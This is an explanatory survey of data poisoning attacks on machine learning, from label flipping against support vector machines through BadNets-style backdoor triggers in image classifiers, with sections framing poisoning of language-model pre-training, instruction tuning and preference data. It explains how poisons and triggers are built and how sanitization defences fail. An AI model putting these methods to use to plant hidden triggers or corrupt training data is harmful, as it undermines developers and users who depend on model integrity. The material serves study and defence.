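# Four generations of data poisoning attacks on machine learning, from flipped labels to language models

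## What data poisoning is and how attacks are compared

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It happens before anyone uses the model, whereas an evasion attack leaves the model alone and disguises an input. A spammer who misspells a telltale word to get past a filter is using evasion. Poisoning changes the filter itself, which can affect any later message.

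Security researchers have worked on data poisoning since the mid-2000s. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers, cites a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest worry about deploying machine learning. The review also counts some public incidents as poisoning, including the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements from its users.

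### Where an attacker can get in

Suppose a company wants to filter spam from its incoming mail. It collects 10,000 old messages, and its staff mark each one as spam or legitimate. Each message is an example, and each mark is a label. A training program then adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, until the filter's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. What the filter treats as spam depends on these examples and labels, because nobody writes a rule for what spam looks like.

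Someone who can change the labels, such as a contractor hired to mark messages, can mislead the filter without changing the messages themselves. An outsider can't change the labels but can send mail. If the company retrains the filter every week on whatever arrived, the outsider's messages enter the training set as whole examples. This route is usually more realistic. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers can seldom reach an existing training database but can often supply new data, for instance to the web repositories and decoy computers that collect malware for training.

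The company might also download a published model and adapt it to its mail, which is called transfer learning. The first and largest round of training is pre-training, and the later round on a smaller dataset is fine-tuning. The publisher may have poisoned the model, and the company never sees the data used to train it. If it is a language model, its developer probably pre-trained it on text scraped from the web, where anyone can publish. The developer then turned it into an assistant through post-training, which covers all the later stages. These include instruction tuning, which uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and training on preference data, which are judgements of which of two responses is better. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) treats pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment as separate stages that an attacker can target. A poisoned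 example is any item that the attacker adds or alters at one of these stages, whether it is an image, a document, an instruction or a rating.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Two attacks that both work 90% of the time may not be comparable if one attacker ran the whole training process and the other could only send emails. Papers therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

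Most attacks have one of three goals. An availability attack makes the model worse in general, for example by sending so much legitimate mail to the spam folder that the company switches the filter off. A targeted attack makes the model err on chosen inputs, such as one competitor's bid for a contract, without altering those inputs when they arrive. A backdoor is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, a word or a context. The resulting behaviour is called the payload. A backdoored mail filter might let through any message containing a certain odd phrase and sort everything else correctly. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both.

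Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the details of training. That is often unrealistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little, and usually builds a stand-in model on similar data, designs the poison against it and hopes the poison works on the real model too. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the exact inputs the model will later see, which papers often leave unstated. Some targeted attacks tune the poison on one photograph and then test it on that same photograph. A camera in the street would never reproduce the image exactly, so a high score in such a test is weak evidence that a physical attack would work.

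Capability is how much data the attacker can change, and in what way. An important restriction is that the attacker may not control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware-sharing platforms, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label attacks use poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a human checker.

An attacker's capabilities also limit which goals make sense. A firm that trains a model for a customer controls the whole training process, but it gains little from an availability attack. The customer will test the model and reject it for poor accuracy, whereas a model with a backdoor will pass the test.

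### What the experiments measure

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. How researchers measure success depends on the type of attack. For a backdoor, they typically train one model and try the trigger on many inputs. An attack on a single photograph either succeeds or fails, so they calculate the rate by repeating the whole attack with different targets. For availability attacks, the measure of success is the damage to ordinary performance.

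Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs without a trigger. An attacker with a targeted or backdoor goal wants it to stay the same, so readers need the figures from before and after the poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records both figures for each attack it covers. It also records whether the attacker trained the model themselves and whether anyone checked that the effect survives further training.

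The amount of poison is measured as a rate or a count. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, measured in examples or in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. One hundred poisoned messages are 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages and 0.01% of a set of a million. For a long time, papers mostly reported the rate, on the assumption that clean data dilutes poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) casts doubt on that assumption for language models. It found that attack success was similar across rates from 0.1% to 5% once the models had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

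### The attacker's problem as a formula

Most poisoning attacks fit a single scheme, which researchers call bilevel, or two-level, optimisation:

choose P to maximise A(θ′), where θ′ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here D is the clean training data, P is the poison and θ is the model's parameters. L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data, and A is the attacker's objective. The attacker picks the poison that maximises A at the parameters the victim's training then finds. The threat model limits the choice of P, for example to no more than 100 examples, or to changes too small to see.

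The definition of A depends on which of the three goals the attacker has. For an availability attack, A is the model's error on clean examples that it did not train on. For a targeted attack, A rises when the model gives the attacker's preferred answer on the chosen inputs and when it stays correct on everything else. For a backdoor attack, A is defined the same way as for a targeted attack, but with the trigger added to the chosen inputs.

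The attacker cannot score a candidate poison without θ′, which only a training run produces. Even a slight change to one poisoned image changes the result of training. Instead of retraining after each small change, the attacker can use calculus to work out how the change would shift the trained parameters. But the exact calculation involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. As Cinà and colleagues explain, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory it needs grows with the square. For a model with a million parameters, small by current standards, the matrix has a trillion entries. Even the restricted task of finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it.

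In practice, attackers approximate the optimisation problem or avoid it. For example, they can stamp a fixed pattern on some training images without any optimisation, although such an attack may be weaker and easier to detect than an optimised one.

### Before the first generation

Which data poisoning attack came first depends on what counts as poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. NIST considers the first to be a 2006 attack on a program that writes detection signatures for computer worms. Zhao and colleagues credit *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson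 and colleagues, 2006), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

Barreno and colleagues asked what happens when an adversary "mis-trains" a system for detecting network intrusions. They separated attacks that influence training from attacks that only probe the finished model. They also classified attacks by whether they were targeted and, separately, by whether they let intrusions through or made the system unusable (an availability attack), so an availability attack could be targeted. Later taxonomies usually combine these last two distinctions.

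They also calculated how many points an attacker needs to shift a very simple detector. The detector draws a sphere of fixed size around normal traffic, flags whatever falls outside and retrains on whatever it accepted. The attacker keeps placing points just inside the edge, on the side nearest the intrusion they want accepted, which moves the sphere in that direction. If the detector starts with N ordinary points, moving the sphere a distance of D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points, or about 1.7 times the original data for one radius and 6.4 times for two. This bound is reassuring for defenders, but it applies only to this detector. The paper also reports an older, more general result by Kearns and Li that is less reassuring. A learner that must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate an adversary only while the adversary's share of the training data is below ε/(1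 + ε), which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%.

In 2008, members of the same group attacked a spam filter that was in public use. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, targeted SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message. If a word appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 90 of 5,000 legitimate ones, its raw spam score is 0.10. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word raises that score to about 0.55.

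The threat model assumed a limited attacker, who could write the body of an email but not its headers. The victim would always train on the attack emails as spam. Because that label was correct, the attack would now be called clean-label poisoning. It came a decade before the image attacks that are now the standard examples.

SpamBayes is also a rare case in which the two-level problem is easy to solve. One word's score does not affect another's, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack email therefore contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might use, and a dictionary comes close. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, 1% of a training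 set of 10,000, it made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so most of the training data was poison when measured in tokens.

A second version, the focused attack, targeted one email that the attacker expected the victim to receive. The attacker guessed some of its words and sent spam full of them. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails.

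The researchers also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without each new message, and rejects the message if including it makes the filter noticeably worse on a sample of known mail. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because a focused attack targets a message that has not yet arrived and so cannot be in the sample. Any defence that checks only for a drop in general performance may have the same weakness.

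### Four generations

The experiments that followed fall roughly into four generations:

1. Mislabelled examples, from about 2011: attackers flip labels in the training data of small classifiers, mostly to make them less accurate overall.
2. Hidden triggers in image classifiers, from 2017: attackers mark some training images with a pattern and relabel them, which leaves a backdoor in a neural network that otherwise works normally.
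3. Attacks that exploit or survive transfer learning, from about 2018: attackers take advantage of developers' habit of reusing pre-trained models, or plant backdoors that outlast the retraining.
4. Attacks on language models, mainly from the early 2020s: attackers plant web text, instructions or preference ratings in the several stages of training that produce a chat assistant.

This report uses the four generations to order the cases, and discusses afterwards whether the division marks anything deeper. The periods overlap. Cinà and colleagues date the first label-flipping attack to 2011 and an optimised version to 2012, and researchers were still flipping labels in 2021, by then to make models fail on whole subgroups of the data. Koh and Liang poisoned the fine-tuning stage in 2017, the same year that backdoors first appeared in image classifiers.

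## Flipped labels against support vector machines

The first generation of attacks mostly targeted the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that was popular before neural networks took over. An SVM treats each example as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and draws a boundary between two classes. When several boundaries would separate the classes, it picks the one with the widest empty margin on either side. When the classes overlap, it lets some points sit inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a price. Training finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

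½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), where f(x) = w·x + b

Each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and C sets the weight given to margin violations. A point labelled +1 with f(x) = 3 is well clear of the boundary on the correct side, so it adds nothing to the sum, and training would produce the same boundary without it. If someone changes its label to −1, its penalty jumps from 0 to 4, and it pulls the boundary towards itself.

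An SVM can also learn a curved boundary by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The experiments below compare a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, with the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which gives a curved one.

### Choosing which labels to flip

The most damaging flip isn't always the obvious one. A classifier simpler than an SVM might put its boundary halfway between the means of two classes. If class A has examples at 1, 2 and 3, and class B has examples at 7, 8 and 9, the means are 2 and 8, so the boundary is 5.

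If the attacker can flip one label, relabelling 7 as A does more harm than relabelling 9, even though 9 is further from the real A examples. Relabelling 9 raises A's mean to 3.75, but it also removes B's highest value, which lowers B's mean to 7.5 and moves the boundary to 5.625. Relabelling 7 gives means of 3.25 and 8.5 and a boundary of 5.875. The classifier then gets a class B item at 5.7 wrong, which it would have got right if the attacker had flipped 9. The flip at 7 is also harder to spot, because 7 is closer to the real A examples.

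With six examples, an attacker can try every combination of flips, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of examples grows. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) report in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* that they gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Picking the flips one at a time doesn't work well either, because each flip can move the boundary and change which flip would do the most harm next.

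This is the two-level problem from the previous section, except that the attacker only changes labels. The attacker may flip at most L labels and wants the SVM trained on the altered labels to perform as badly as possible against the true ones.

### Three papers on the search

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, used a heuristic to choose which labels to flip. They drew many candidate sets of flips at random and kept the most damaging one. The draws favoured points that the SVM classified confidently, since these have no influence on the boundary until someone mislabels them. They also favoured combinations of flips that would turn the boundary in the same direction.

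Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the guessing with an optimisation method called ALFA. It looks for a relabelled training set that the original SVM would fit badly and the new SVM will fit well. The method enters every training example twice, once with each label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1. It then alternates between two steps:

- Hold the weights fixed and train an SVM on the weighted copies.
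- Hold that SVM fixed and move weight, within the budget, to the flipped copies that it fits much better than the original SVM did.

After 5 to 10 rounds the weights settle, and the attacker flips the labels whose flipped copies have the most weight. This took about three seconds on 300 examples. The researchers call the result "near-optimal", but they couldn't check how close it was to the optimum because their exhaustive search never finished.

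They compared ALFA with random flips and two other simple strategies. Nearest-first flips the points closest to the boundary, as a careless labeller might when cases are hard to tell apart. Furthest-first flips the points furthest from it, like a malicious labeller who gets the easy cases wrong on purpose. The first test used artificial data with two coordinates, 100 training examples and 20 flips. These are the error rates on 800 fresh examples:

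| True pattern and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

The linear SVM on the straight pattern lost little accuracy even when a fifth of the labels were flipped at random. A model's tolerance of random mistakes is therefore poor evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

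The second test measured how many labels an attacker must flip in ten real datasets to bring the error rate to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. With 200 training examples and an RBF kernel, ALFA needed to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the dataset, while random flipping needed between 6.6% and 41.8%. The lowest figures overstate the attack's strength because they come from a dataset called covtype. The plotted error there is above 35% at every budget, so the classifier had little accuracy to lose.

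ALFA beat furthest-first on all ten datasets with the RBF kernel. With the linear kernel, its advantage mostly disappeared. At the same training size, furthest-first needed fewer flips on four datasets and tied with ALFA on a fifth. So an attacker facing a linear SVM could do about as well by mislabelling the most clear-cut cases, without any optimisation. But furthest-first can overshoot. On some datasets it pushed the error above 50%, at which point a defender could recover useful predictions by reversing every answer.

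The number of labels an attacker had to flip grew with the training set. For the linear kernel, the share of labels needed stayed roughly constant, so the count rose in proportion. For the RBF kernel, the share itself rose. On the seismic dataset, it went from 4.3% of 100 labels to 9.6% of 300, or from about 4 flips to about 29. More clean data made these classifiers harder to ruin, in contrast to the later language-model results. But the goals differ, because an attacker who wants to make a classifier useless in general has to overcome what it learned from all the correct examples.

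Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) brought the two lines of work together in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, which first appeared in 2015. They revised ALFA and the 2011 method and added two new ways to search for labels to flip. One treats labels as continuous numbers, adjusts them in the direction that raises the error, and rounds them to decide which to flip. The other grows several sets of flips in parallel, tries random changes to each, and discards the sets that raise the error least.

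On five real datasets with 500 training examples each, flipping 20% of the labels with these four methods brought the error close to 50%, while the error hardly reached 30% with random, nearest-first or furthest-first flips. The method that grows sets of flips was often the strongest but took much more computing time. On artificial data with a curved pattern, flipping 10% of the labels raised an RBF classifier's error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

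Earlier theorists recommended bounded kernels, such as RBF, because they limit the influence of any single extreme point. That protection is little use against label flipping, which leaves the points where they are. A boundary that can curve may even be easier to distort than a straight one.

### What the attacker needs

All these attacks require control over labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe some realistic ways to get it. Someone with an account on a collaborative spam filter can mislabel their own messages, and some malware detectors prompt users to confirm or correct their verdicts. Paid crowd workers can also mislabel data. Chat models later made a similar attack possible, in which the attacker flips preference ratings.

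The assumption about knowledge is harder to satisfy. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the training data and the learner, and left attackers with partial knowledge to future work. They also assumed that every label is equally easy to flip, although a reviewer would surely question a blatant error sooner than a borderline one. Their error rates are best read as showing how fragile an SVM can be. A crowd worker who sees only a few hundred of the examples would probably do less damage.

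### Adding points and shifting features

An attacker who can't change existing labels may still be able to submit new examples. In the midpoint classifier, adding one point at 20 with label A raises A's mean to 6.5 and moves the boundary to 7.25, past the genuine B example at 7. No single flip could move the boundary that far, because a flip only relabels an existing point.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out where to place such a point. They started with a copy of a training example, gave it the wrong label, and calculated how a small change to its features would alter the trained SVM. Then they moved the point a small step in the most damaging direction, updated the SVM, and repeated this until the error stopped rising. With a linear SVM, the damage can keep growing as the point moves further away, so they limited how far it could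 go.

The researchers tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from an ordinary mislabelled digit, so its first step shows the effect of a single random wrong label. Optimising the pixels did much more damage. The final images are odd-looking blends of the two digits. The lower part of a 7, for example, straightens until it resembles a 1. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, which the researchers attributed to the small datasets.

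Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave a more general solution. For SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression, a set of equations describes any solution that minimizes the training loss. Mei and Zhu replaced the inner training problem with those equations and solved the resulting single-level problem by following the gradient. Their objective also penalizes every change to the data, so the method looks for the least tampering that achieves the attacker's goal.

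The attacker's goals were more specific than general damage to the model. In one experiment, the attacker altered the measurements of 1,600 wines so that an SVM would treat alcohol content as almost the only sign of quality. In another, the attacker made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". Both attacks needed less total change to the data than a simpler alternative.

A third experiment used 101 years of records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. A line fitted to the data slopes downwards, which indicates warming, and the attacker wanted it flat. The attacker could change only the day counts, which serve as the labels. When the attack minimised the sum of the squared changes, it adjusted the whole record a little. When it minimised the sum of the absolute changes, it changed one year at the end of the record by a large amount, so an analyst would look for quite different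 signs in the two cases.

The method requires changes that can be made gradually, but a class label is either flipped or not. Mei and Zhu left label flipping to future work.

### Removing outliers

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had proposed an SVM that corrects for label noise. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that it coped with random flips but still did badly against ALFA. The more common defence was to delete suspicious examples before training.

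In the midpoint example, a defender might delete any point more than 6 away from its class mean. This would remove the single poisoned point at 20, since A's mean is 6.5 and the genuine examples are all within 5.5 of it. But three poisoned points at 20 would raise A's mean to 11. The poisoned points would then be 9 away from the mean and the genuine example at 1 would be 10 away, so no cut-off could remove the poisoned points and keep all the genuine examples.

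In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) considered a defender who deletes points too far from the centre of their class and trains an SVM on the rest. They asked how much damage any attack could do to this classifier, including attacks nobody had invented yet. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the most damaging point that would survive the filter, given the current model, and then adjusts the model in response. The successive models give an upper limit on the damage, and the points form a real attack. If this attack does almost as much damage as the limit allows, no other attack could do much more.

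When the filter was given the true class centres, it worked well on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. The same kind of filter failed on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to add harmful data that doesn't look unusual.

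In practice, a defender doesn't know the true centres. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated them from the poisoned data, the image datasets were still certifiably safe with up to 5% poison. At 30%, an attacker could exploit the same weakness as in the midpoint example, shifting the estimated centres to raise the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%.

The certificates also assume that performance on the training data resembles performance on new data, and that deleting outliers does little harm to the clean data. They cover attackers who add points, but don't account for the correct example that a label flip also removes.

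*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented attacks designed to get past such filters. It also discussed defences that compare new data with a trusted set. A defender with enough trusted data could avoid the problem by training on that alone, but collecting it may be expensive or impossible, and a clean-label attack might still contaminate it.

### Certifying individual predictions

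A limit on the average error doesn't help the person whose loan application the classifier gets wrong. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) therefore guaranteed that each prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had flipped up to r of the training labels.

Imagine training a huge number of classifiers, each after flipping every training label at random with probability q. They vote on a new input, and the majority wins. A few malicious flips make little difference among so many random ones, so they can't overturn a large majority. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

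r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

With q = 0.4 and 99% of the vote, the formula guarantees that up to 19 flipped labels cannot change the prediction. The guarantee falls to 6 flips with 90% of the vote and to none with 60%. If q is lowered to 0.1, even a 99% majority has no guarantee. A defender therefore wants a high q, but too much noise makes the classifiers disagree and shrinks the majority.

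Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided training all those classifiers by using a linear method that let them calculate a safe lower limit on the vote directly, with little extra computation. On Dogfish, 81.3% of predictions were both correct and certified against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1%. That attacker is unrealistically strong, because the calculation lets them choose a different set of flips for each test image, while a real attacker must use one set for all of them. Without any attack, the defence lowered accuracy on MNIST-1-7 from 99.1% to 94.5%.

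The linear classifier can use features extracted by a pre-trained neural network, so the method can be applied to photographs. But the guarantee covers only flipped labels, not poisoning of the network itself.

### From worse accuracy to backdoors

Neural networks are much harder to degrade with wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled handwritten digit and still got more than 90% accuracy. The true digit keeps a small lead on average, because 100 random labels spread evenly over ten digits give each digit about 10, and the correct label raises the true digit's count to about 11. But random noise is the easiest case, and an attacker would concentrate the wrong labels where they do the most harm.

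Finding those labels takes a lot of computation. Mei and Zhu's shortcut relies on a convex training problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one, and training a deep network is not convex. Lu, Kamath and Yu found in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) that existing attacks of this general kind had little effect on neural networks.

Label changes became more dangerous when attackers stopped trying to lower overall accuracy. Jha, Hayase and Oh, in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), planted a backdoor in image classifiers without altering any training images, so a defender who inspected only the images would have found nothing wrong. They trained a model on conventionally poisoned images, which contained the backdoor's trigger, and recorded how its parameters changed during training. They then searched for label changes that would push a model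 trained on clean images along a similar path. When they changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points.

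## BadNets and hidden triggers in image classifiers

The first backdoors in image classifiers combined wrong labels with altered images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started from the problem that training a large neural network could take weeks on many graphics processors, so many people paid a cloud service to train one or adapted a model they had downloaded. Either way, they ended up with millions of parameters that someone else had produced and nobody could read like ordinary program code.

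### The dishonest trainer

In the main threat model, a customer sends a trainer the training data and the design of a network, such as the number and size of its layers, and the trainer sends back the parameters. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on labelled images held back for testing. The trainer never sees those images but can do anything during training, including adding data, changing the settings and writing parameters by hand.

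The trainer can't change the network's architecture. Without that restriction the attack would be trivial, because the trainer could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first. Gu and colleagues tested whether one ordinary network could learn both to classify images and to recognize the trigger. They copied some of the training images, stamped a trigger on the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the original images and the copies together.

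BadNets first tested its attack on a small network that classified handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. BadNets tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In the worst case, the attack failed on 0.09% of images with the trigger, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. This attack worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

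The next experiment used 8,612 images from a dataset of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Some networks learned to classify a stop sign with a trigger as a speed limit sign. Another learned to put any sign with the yellow square in a random wrong class.

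| Attack | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit read as the next | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Stop sign read as speed limit, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop sign read as speed limit, bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop sign read as speed limit, flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Any sign put in a wrong class, yellow square | 90.0% | 86.4% | 98.7% |

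With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that isn't visible in the averages. A customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed it. The last row slightly overstates the attack's success, because the yellow square made even the honestly trained network misread 18% of signs.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This suggests that the trigger can work outside edited images, but the test used only one photograph.

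### Why the network learns the trigger

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, later ones to more complex shapes, and the last layer weighs up these features to choose a label. Suppose the last layer of a sign classifier calculates

score = 3s − wt

and answers "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. Here s is 1 if the picture looks like a stop sign and −1 if it looks like a speed-limit sign, and t is 1 if there is a yellow sticker and 0 if there isn't. At first the network ignores stickers, so w is 0.

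Now the attacker adds stop signs with stickers and labels them "speed limit". Each one scores 3, but its label requires a negative score. Training raises w, because t is 0 in every clean image and so the change doesn't affect the scores of clean images. Shrinking the weight of 3 instead would make the network worse at ordinary signs. Once w reaches 5, a stop sign with a sticker scores −2 and the network calls it a speed limit.

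Ordinary testing misses this backdoor because a stop sign without a sticker scores 3 whether w is 0 or 5. The customer could test the network on a million clean images and learn nothing about w.

Gu and colleagues found that some of the pattern detectors in the first layer of their digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. In their traffic-sign classifier, three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present.

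### Retraining on Swedish signs

The second threat model in *BadNets* involves transfer learning. The victim downloads the backdoored US classifier and adapts it to five classes of Swedish signs. The victim keeps the layers that extract features and trains new final layers using only clean Swedish images.

The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a US model without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the other network's to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore still caused extra mistakes, but it no longer misled the network almost every time.

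The neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers the victim had kept, and they still responded to it. The new final layers had been trained only on clean images, which did not activate those neurons, so these layers had probably never learned any particular response to their activation.

An attacker can strengthen the effect before publishing the model by multiplying the weights that feed those neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network, the drop Gu and colleagues report in their summary. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. Later attackers designed backdoors to survive retraining.

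The researchers then looked at how people obtained such models. The most popular source at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. Many entries had no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that nobody has altered a file. One model's checksum didn't match its file, probably because the model's author had updated only one of them, but none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

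### A few images and no knowledge of the model

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a far weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network's design, has never seen the training data, and can only add a small number of labelled images. The paper's example is an insider who helps collect photographs for a company's face-recognition door and wants to be mistaken for a colleague who can enter more rooms.

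The tests used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, the attacker took one photograph of a face, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them as someone else. In all ten repeats of the experiment, the trained network recognised the face as the wrong person every time. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

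Five images out of 600,000 is a tiny amount, but the test was easy because it used only the original photograph and new noisy copies of it, with each pixel changed by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. An insider at a real door would have a different expression and be in different light than in the photograph.

A trigger that works on any face needs more poison. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds:

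- **A pattern blended over the whole image.** The attacker can make it faint in the training images, to escape notice, and stronger later. With 115 poisoned images containing 20% random noise, the trigger worked on 54% of faces at the same strength and 97% at a strength of 50%.
- **A pair of glasses pasted onto the face.** With 57 poisoned images, medium-sized purple sunglasses worked about 90% of the time.

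Those 57 images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but the dataset has only about 470 images per person. For an average target, the poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of those labeled with that person's name. That may be one reason so few were enough.

The choice of trigger mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues blended the glasses in faintly during training, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses, but with the same number of images, large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. With 577 images, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

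They also tested real glasses on five friends, whom they photographed from five angles. To test one person as the attacker, they poisoned the training data with photographs of the other four and some edited images. The sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people after 40 poisoned images, but not in every photograph of the other three even after 200. With reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, the attack worked in at least 20% of each person's photographs, which could still be enough for an intruder who can try several times.

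Simple defences failed. Counting the images per person did not expose the poisoning, because the counts were already uneven. Deleting the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poison. Retraining only the last layer of a network already trained on clean faces gave mixed results. The purple sunglasses then needed 230 poisoned images to pass 90%, but the random-noise pattern needed only 11 to reach almost 100%.

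### Backdoors with correct labels

All these attacks leave evidence in the training set, such as a picture of a plane with the label "bird". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how easily a defender might find it. They poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the rest by how badly the label seemed to fit. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 poisoned ones, and a person checking them would have seen that the labels were wrong.

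They also measured how many poisoned images the original attack needs. Gu and colleagues had reported that it worked when stamped images made up 10% of the digit training set, but hadn't looked closely for a minimum. The attack worked on CIFAR-10 with 75 stamped and mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training data.

The obvious way to avoid wrong labels, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

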